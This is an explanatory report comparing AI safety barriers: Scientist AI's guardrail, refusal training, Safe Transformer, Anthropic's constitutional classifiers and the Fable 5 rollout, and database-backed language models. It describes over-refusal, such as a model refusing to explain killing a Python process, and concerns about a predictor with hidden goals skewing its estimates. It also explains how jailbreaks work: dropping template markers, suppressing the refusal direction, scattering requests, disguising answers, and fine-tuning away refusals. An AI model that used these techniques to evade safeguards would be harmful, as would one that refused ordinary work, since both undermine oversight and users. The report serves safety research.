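Suppose an AI agent maintains a clinic's computers and wants to install a software patch. One earlier trial of the patch failed. Theory A is that the network dropped out during the trial, and theory B is that the patch corrupts patient records. Theory B takes two more bits to state, so its prior is a quarter of A's. If these are the only candidates, A's prior is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. But the failed trial is four times as probable under B (0.4) as under A (0.1). Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.08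 for both theories, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

The table gives illustrative chances that the clinic loses records, with a threshold of 0.05.

| Proposed action | Harm if A is true | Harm if B is true | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install on the live server | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.31 | Blocked |
| Install on an isolated copy | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.01 | Permitted |

A system that had settled on theory A would have estimated the risk to the live server at 0.01 and let the agent proceed. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence common in ordinary training, which doesn't reward a network for keeping a second explanation once it has one that fits. They also suggest an even stricter guardrail that blocks anything that breaks the rule on even one plausible reading. This would also block more harmless actions and answers for ordinary users.

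The 2026 version compares releasing an answer with withholding it. It measures the added harm in log-odds:

added harm = logit P(harm | released) − logit P(harm | withheld), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A negative result counts as zero. For example, a threshold of 0.5 blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.65 or more.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Added harm | Decision at 0.5 |
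|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 2.31 | Withheld |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | Released |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.09 | Released |

The last answer raises the chance of harm by 0.02, more than twice as much as the first, but the guardrail releases it because the odds rise by only a small proportion. This measure suits rare catastrophes better than harms that are already common. The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being the safe choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

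Small releases can also add up. If someone splits a dangerous request into 20 questions and each answer adds 0.10, the total could reach 2.0, enough to multiply the odds of harm by about seven. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit on the harm from all releases together. It leaves developers to work out how this limit should relate to the limit on each answer.

### Whether the predictor would stay neutral

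A guardrail is of little use if the system behind it has goals and skews its estimates to serve them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, argues that developers train current models to please users, which makes the models sensitive to the effects of their own words. In LawZero's design, the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, learns only from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

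Observations made after release can still enter the data for a later version, which resembles the slow loop that Kulveit and colleagues described for language models. Bengio and colleagues respond that such observations enter only as ordinary evidence and never as a reward.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

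They group randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities, and define R as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training gives no signal that favours such errors.

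They illustrate this with a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to miss 100 dangerous turns for each user, or 10,000 in all. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of each error, independently of the others, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000. This figure depends heavily on independence, because a Predictor that generally underestimated slow psychological harm could make most of these errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, but that C and R cannot be computed directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but could not certify that it is small.

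The Scientist AI proposal also leaves open whether the Predictor would reveal everything it has learned. A component called the Explainer puts the reasons for an estimate into words, but the network might encode beliefs that it cannot express this way.

### What LawZero has built

Most of Scientist AI remains a plan. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the methods they wanted to use for generating theories had worked only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI companies. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but gives no complete algorithm. It leaves for future work tests of the conversion and of whether the Predictor is suitably cautious.

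In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Its list of publications includes an experiment on whether existing language models recognise noise that researchers add to their internal signals. The experiment is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is being trained, but it does not test the Predictor.

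A simpler guardrail may come first. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool companies could attach to existing models. The 2025 paper describes a short-term version that fine-tunes an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. Such a tool would be similar to the classifiers companies already use. The safety argument for a Predictor trained from scratch would not apply to it, because the underlying model would have learned by imitating people.

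### Answers that change what they predict

For cases like the bank-run forecasts, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for instance because someone deleted it at once. This removes any benefit from steering readers, but the answer then describes a world in which nobody read it, so publishing it may make it wrong. The assumption that nobody sees the answer may also contradict what the system knows, in which case the conditional probability is zero divided by zero and any answer would count as correct.

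In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the operator published a given forecast. When several forecasts would each prove accurate if published, separate software chooses among them by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. The choice that Demski's news network faced remains, but auditors could inspect the rule used to make it.

### Turning the answering system into an agent

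Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could take the user's place in this loop. Scientist AI has no goals of its own, but each question includes the user's goal, and the program stores the memory that the inference machine lacks.

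In reply, they propose using a second instance of Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks answers before they reach the world. They say it must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that laws and security measures are also needed. *Safety from Honesty* proposes putting agency in openly written software that the Predictor checks, but leaves the safety of such agents to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Predictor as one part of a larger design that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

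Any checker is also limited in what it can predict. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for every program that labels agents safe or unsafe, there is an agent it always mislabels. The proof constructs an agent that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A guardrail that examines one action at a time has an easier task, because the dangerous request is visible before anyone carries it out. But it faces the same difficulty when the request is to run an unfamiliar program.

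Deliberate misuse remains the largest gap in the design as a barrier against harmful outputs. When LawZero announced the 2026 paper, it said the paper's argument covers the risk of the Predictor developing hidden goals but does not by itself cover people misusing the system. The 2025 paper mentions bioweapon design as an example of misuse and relies on the guardrail to withhold the answer. Someone who stole the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail and, if the design worked as intended, get accurate answers with a reliable estimate of how far to trust each one.

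## Refusal training and classifiers: a barrier over knowledge the model keeps

The guardrail planned for Scientist AI would check the answers of a system that keeps everything it has learned. AI companies already use refusal training and classifiers as output barriers of this kind. Both leave hazardous knowledge in the weights, but they work well enough that a separate knowledge store would have to offer something they lack to be worth adding.

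### How developers train a model to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any document, including instructions for making a poison. Developers often start to change this by training the model on demonstrations, which pair requests with the responses a good assistant would give. For a harmful request, the response is a refusal. The model learns to give each token of the refusal a higher probability, just as it learned to predict other text.

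Developers also ask people to compare pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r, usually by the rule

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If a refusal scores 3 and a set of instructions scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. A variant called Direct Preference Optimization uses the same comparisons to train the language model without a reward model.

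Comparing responses takes a lot of human labour. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, uses a model to make many of the comparisons by judging responses against written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models describes training them toward the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic also pays people to choose between responses and to test its models with hostile requests.

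All these methods score only the text that a model produces. A model would get the same score whether it had lost the recipe for a toxin or could recall it but refused to share it, so the training doesn't push the model to forget the recipe. Unlearning, by contrast, tries to change the weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge at all.

A small change in formatting can weaken refusals. Chat software wraps each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left out the markers after the message when they gave harmful requests to three open models. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Leaving out markers adds no knowledge to a model, so whatever the models then disclosed was already in their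 weights. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures don't show how useful the other answers were. Users of a hosted service usually cannot leave out the markers, because the provider's software adds the template.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and their co-authors got a clue about where refusal happens from the missing markers. They compared a model's internal state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last token of the template that follows. At both points the model has processed the whole request.

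At each point and each layer, they averaged the internal states for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. They then took requests that the model had handled wrongly and measured which average each one resembled more:

score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative scores. The internal state tracked whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the state tracked whether the model was about to refuse.

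The researchers computed two directions from these averages, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either direction to Llama 3's internal state made the model refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

To separate the two, the researchers needed a case in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to turn off the lights in a room, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer toward "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.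 This is better evidence than the clusters alone, because the researchers changed the internal state and saw the answer change.

The finding means that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and their co-authors examined three families of jailbreak: strings of text optimised to produce agreement, elaborate templates around the request, and persuasive rewording. The first two mostly suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. The refusal directions were also more alike across subjects than the harmfulness directions. If one shared signal produces refusals for weapons, fraud and hacking, suppressing it could remove the refusals for all three at once.

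The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal and ignores the model's decision to refuse. It needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless example requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Requests the model handled wrongly | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
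|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with optimised text added | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, with persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in most of these cases, but it still missed almost half of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted. All three models are also small and date from 2023 or 2024. When the researchers trained the models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could therefore keep using such a detector, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware would leave it out. The researchers also did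 not test training aimed at the harmfulness signal itself.

### A refusal switch inside the network

Latent Guard reads a signal that ordinary training happened to produce, whereas Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one into the model in *Safe Transformer*. They object that refusal training spreads safety behaviour across billions of parameters, where nobody can read why a model refused or correct a mistake. Their design adds a module halfway up the network that reads the whole request and sets a safety bit s to 1 for "help" or 0 for "refuse". The upper layers receive this bit along with others that encode variations in style.

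They added the module to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. The module learned to classify 36,000 requests, half safe and half unsafe.
2. The upper layers learned to obey the bit. Each of 9,000 ordinary requests appeared twice, once with a helpful answer and s = 1 and once with a refusal and s = 0. Because the request was the same both times, only the bit could tell the network which response to give.

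Feng and colleagues report that attacks produced a harmful answer 0 to 0.7% of the time on two of their three sets of test questions. On the third, the rate was usually below 4% but reached 18.6% to 20.4% when the attack added text to the end of the request. The average over all the tests was about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model and 16.6% for a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was trained only on helpful answers to ordinary requests, so this result doesn't show how the safety bit would compare with further refusal training on the same model.

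The low success rate also came with frequent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Feng and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful requests.

| Version of the model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| The module sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Researchers fix the bit at "help" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
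| Researchers fix the bit at "refuse" | 0% | 100% |

The model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task, apparently because of the word "kill". XSTest consists of borderline cases, so ordinary users would see fewer such mistakes than the table suggests. But they would notice other losses, such as in school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% even with the bit at "help". Feng and colleagues attribute this drop partly to training data that contained no mathematics.

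The third row shows that changing one bit restores nearly all the original model's behaviour, including its willingness to answer harmful requests. Feng and colleagues accept this for research because a user who can only send prompts cannot set the bit. But anyone with the weights can set it, and making the bit easy for developers to find and inspect makes it just as easy for attackers to find.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

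A provider can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to decide what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, which starts with a written list of rules about what content to allow and block. Developers use other models to generate many example conversations from the rules, then train the classifiers on them. They can change what the system blocks by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

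The original system had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's responses. It refused 0.38% of queries in ordinary use and increased computation by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could hide a request from the input classifier by scattering its parts through harmless text. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent words for dangerous substances, so that the output classifier did not flag it.

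Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions in normal conditions, but only 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

To fix this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request that prompted it. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the message that set up the code. This classifier needed more compute, so they reduced the amount by screening in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they don't block anything by themselves.

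In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe. Like Latent Guard, it reads the internal state that the main model has already computed. It multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

z_probe = w · (internal state) + b.

For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

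z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier rates it harmless, with a score of −1. The combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, well below the probe's own score, so adding the classifier can prevent a false alarm. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

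Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the systems and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused in ordinary use | Relative computing cost |
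|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the fall in cost. The latest version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the earlier design still added 23%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The latest version refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% in the original paper, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. These figures count every refusal, whether or not the query was harmless.

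The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but thin. Testers found one vulnerability in the latest version in 198,000 attempts. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found about two, so the result does not establish that the latest version is safer. In about 1,700 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning a single method that works on all eight questions at the required level of detail. The bounty testers had not found one for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

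### One model behind two levels of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic used classifiers to release one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to selected organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Running different classifiers for different customers controls access without the expense of training several models.

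When a classifier detects a request in a restricted area, it redirects the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. At launch, the restricted areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers. The system card adds help with developing frontier AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback therefore combines two barriers, the classifier and the weaker model's limited ability. If the classifier correctly detects a restricted request, the answer comes from a model that cannot do the most dangerous work, however the user phrases the request.

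Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. In tests where no one tried to evade them, the cybersecurity classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the blocks are meant to keep Mythos-level ability from people who would use it for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

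Users also gave up some privacy. Anthropic required a 30-day record of all traffic on both models, including that of business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect such attacks.

### Why Fable 5 went offline for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models, requiring Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) also attributes the suspension to an export directive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client summary by the law firm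 Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The reason for the order is known mainly from Anthropic's own account. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after it learned of their report. Anthropic says less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities in its tests. It also says every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, which would mean the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability.

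Anthropic attributes the episode partly to a deliberate "safety margin". Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look clearly innocent to get through. A jailbreak may therefore release only material that was never dangerous, which Anthropic believes happened with the Amazon technique. That conclusion depends on Anthropic's own judgment of what counts as dangerous, and the company had an obvious interest in finding the material harmless. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

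During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed to grade jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
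- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

The suspension exposed a weakness in access control as well as in the classifiers. A provider can treat users differently only if it knows enough about them, and Anthropic could not apply a rule about nationality. A knowledge store with restricted sections would have had the same problem.

### Moving the line after release

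A barrier made of rules and classifiers is easy to revise, and Anthropic has revised Fable 5's repeatedly. At launch, the barrier blocked almost all biology questions. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results and symptoms, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

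Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows the new model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them. In June, what the government and Anthropic treated as a bypass of the safeguards included finding vulnerabilities. It is hard to tell from the 60% figure whether the classifiers became more accurate or merely more permissive.

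A barrier at storage can take much longer to revise. If developers leave virology out of training and later decide that doctors need some of it, they have to teach the model the missing material. An external memory would be quicker to change if someone had already sorted its contents. Some newer guardrails also learn from a store of past attacks, so developers don't have to retrain them for each new one.

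### Judging the request instead of the subject

Besides being quicker to revise, barriers at output can take account of the conversation, while a storage barrier requires developers to decide what to withhold before anyone asks. This matters most for dual-use knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A system without any knowledge of toxins could not have helped them.

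In practice, classifiers often end up sorting requests by subject. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and Fable 5's classifiers still block whole areas of professional biology. Anthropic checks the identity of genuine researchers and grants them access through a separate programme. The same kind of programme could control access to a restricted knowledge store, so this advantage is not unique to classifiers.

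Barriers at output have an advantage with dangers that nobody listed in advance. To filter training data or lock part of a memory, developers first have to identify the hazardous material. Refusal training can extend from its examples to new requests, and Latent Guard's performance on unfamiliar requests suggests that the harmfulness signal can too. It is uncertain how far refusal training extends. Feng and colleagues attribute the high attack success on their third set of questions to the differences between those questions and the training data. Anthropic's classifiers cover the subjects in their written rules, so they depend on someone having thought of the danger.

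In a system like Fable 5, the model may refuse an attacker who can only send prompts, a classifier may intervene, or Anthropic may notice a pattern in the stored traffic. Even a successful disguise may leave the model too impaired to help with difficult work. Anthropic thinks ruling out jailbreaks altogether is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone can use them widely.

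An attacker who has the weights avoids most of these obstacles. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so a thief who took one would have the other. The thief would still have to overcome the model's trained refusals. In experiments by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters began to accept new harmful requests after fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples. The researchers didn't need experts to write the answers in those examples, because the models wrote them after the refusal direction was suppressed.

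## Limited Memory Language Models: facts moved into a database

Anyone who steals the weights of an ordinary language model also gets the facts stored in them. A team at Cornell University has trained small models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) call such a model a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM). Their 2025 preprint, which used the name Large Memory Language Model, describes the method and its results in detail. The team mainly wanted to make small models more accurate and their facts easier to inspect and correct, not to block harmful answers. But the design is a direct test of whether a model can use facts that its weights do not hold.

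### From text to lookups

Zhao and colleagues divide knowledge by how widely a model can use it. The fact that people have mothers and are born in some particular place helps with a great many sentences, so it stays in the weights. Napoleon's birth date helps with very few, so it goes into the database. Each entry consists of an entity, a relation and a value:

(Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769.

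Before training, the team had to mark such facts throughout the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This took three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, marked the facts in a small set of passages and inserted a lookup before each one.
2. A smaller model removed lookups that were malformed, too specific or impossible to predict from the preceding text. GPT-4o could read ahead in each passage, but a model that is still writing a sentence cannot.
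3. Another small model learned from the remaining examples and annotated the rest of the text.

The resulting database held 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities. The language model later learned from the same annotations when to look something up and when to rely on its weights.

### One sentence in training

In the raw sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769," the annotator inserts a lookup before the date and separates the lookup's parts with special markers. The date then appears twice, once as the value from the database and once in the original sentence. The table shows which pieces the model must learn to predict.

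| Piece of the annotated text | Where it comes from | Counts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original sentence | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup | Annotator | Yes |
| Napoleon, a separator, Birth Date | Annotator | Yes |
| A marker that requests the value | Annotator | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Database | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | Software | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original sentence | Yes |

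Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the correct next token:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

In an LMLM, the sum covers only the pieces with "yes" in the last column. Leaving out the other pieces is called masking them from the loss.

Suppose Napoleon's birth date is a single token and the model would give it a probability of 0.001 from memory. In ordinary training, the date adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, which pushes the weights to store it. In an LMLM, the date first appears as the database value, where it adds nothing to the loss. When it appears again in the original sentence, the model can copy it. If the model now gives it a probability of 0.95, it adds only about 0.05. The model still trains on the date, but because copying keeps the loss low, training does little to make the weights store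 it.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by training models on invented facts. With the ordinary loss, the models soon became good at predicting the database values, a sign that they were memorising those values, but with masking they stayed bad at it throughout training.

### What the model writes once the entry is gone

For example, the model writes "Napoleon was born on", then opens a lookup and writes a query. Software finds the database entry closest in meaning to the query. If their similarity score is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the software inserts the entry's value. The model usually repeats that value and continues writing.

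Suppose an operator has deleted Napoleon's birth date and no other entry reaches a score of 0.6. The software then inserts the word "unknown". Zhao and colleagues did not train the model for this case, so it might copy the word and write "Napoleon was born on unknown", or it might make up a date. In one biography in their preprint, the model queried the database for the year in which the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club, received the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and wrote "2013", which suggests that it would sometimes make up a date.

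An invented quantity in a toxin recipe would be of little use to an attacker. But a nurse who asked about a dose that an operator had deleted from the database might also get an invented number, which would look like any other answer. With refusal training, the user at least knows that the model is withholding something.

Removing a fact also requires deleting every version of it. The 54.6 million entries use 8.5 million different relations, so the annotator almost certainly did not use one standard label for each kind of fact. If one entry for Napoleon's date of birth is deleted but another remains under "Born" or "Date of Birth", the search may well find the remaining one. It might instead return a similar entry, such as the birth date of Napoleon's son, and the model would then state a false date backed by a database entry.

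### How the models compare with ordinary ones

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and an ordinary model matched to each in size, architecture and training text. They first compared perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. When the LMLMs wrote their own queries, at places in the text that the researchers had fixed, their perplexity was on average 1.98 points lower than the ordinary models'.

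The evaluation also included two tests of factual knowledge. In FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and its score is the share of its statements that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, it completes sentences such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the answer is "actor". A third score is the average of five multiple-choice tests of language understanding, on which random guessing would score 30.7.

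| Model | FactScore | T-REx | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 37.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 37.8 |
| The same LMLM with its database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | not reported |

With its database, the LMLM performed nearly as well as a model about 18 times its size. It also matched the ordinary model on language understanding. But both models scored only seven points above guessing, so they had little ability to lose, and the match is weak evidence that the method does no harm.

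The row with the database off matters most for a barrier. The LMLM's biographies were about as inaccurate as the ordinary model's, which were already poor. On T-REx, it kept 74% of the ordinary model's score, and the other three LMLMs kept between 75% and 81%. Some of these correct answers are probably guesses, since many people with Wikipedia pages are actors and the test accepts the right word anywhere among the first five. But Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights, and these scores cannot be used to separate that knowledge from lucky guesses.

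### Forgetting ten authors

TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, is a cleaner test of deletion because its facts are invented. It contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. A model learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them, ten in this experiment. Because the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can train a comparison model that has never encountered those ten. If the unlearning worked, the two models should behave alike.

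TOFU checks this with a statistical test that produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models behaved the same. By convention, a value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. TOFU also measures whether the model can still answer questions about the other fictional authors, real authors and the world.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a model with about a billion parameters, to use lookups. They then taught it about the fictional authors with the database values masked, and deleted the entries for the ten authors. The p-value was above 0.05 and the other scores did not fall. They compared deletion with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. NPO needed further training and reduced the model's general performance, while the LMLM needed only the deletion.

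However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete. They knew this because GPT-4o had annotated all 4,000 questions and answers, and they assumed that the database covered everything the model had learned about the authors. A real hazardous fact could appear in thousands of documents under different names, some of which the annotator might have missed. A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test found no clear difference, not that none exists.

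### Co-LMLM: a query without words

A table of entities, relations and values is poorly suited to facts such as the purpose of an oil company's emergency plan. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with an index of short passages copied from the training text. The "Co" stands for "continuous-query", because the model searches with a vector rather than a written query.

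When the model needs a fact, it writes a single marker. The software finds the stored vector closest to the model's internal state at that marker and inserts the matching passage, and the model continues. People can still read and delete the passages, each of which links to its source document. Forming a query this way took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 milliseconds for a version of the model that wrote out a question each time.

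As in the earlier design, training masks the facts themselves. It also has to teach the model to produce an internal state that leads to the right entry. For each fact, the annotator writes a question, such as "When did Stefan Gierowski die?" The model processes the question separately, and training makes its state at the fact resemble its state at the matching question more than its states at the other questions in the batch. If s is the similarity between two states, the penalty for one fact is

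−log [exp(s_match / 0.07) / Σ exp(s / 0.07)],

where the sum covers all the questions in the batch. With only two questions and similarities of 0.8 for the right one and 0.6 for the wrong one, the fraction comes to about 0.95, so the penalty is small. The small divisor turns a modest lead in similarity into a clear preference. Training applies the same penalty in the other direction, from question to fact, and adds the average to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.25.

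Co-LMLM's annotator extracted about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million when Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the earlier relational design with improved annotation. They also trained a version of Co-LMLM on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, which brought the index to 2.2 billion entries, but most tests used only the Wikipedia index.

The table gives results for models with 360 million parameters. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things, and SimpleQA contains deliberately difficult questions that each have one short answer.

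| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia: ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Relational LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
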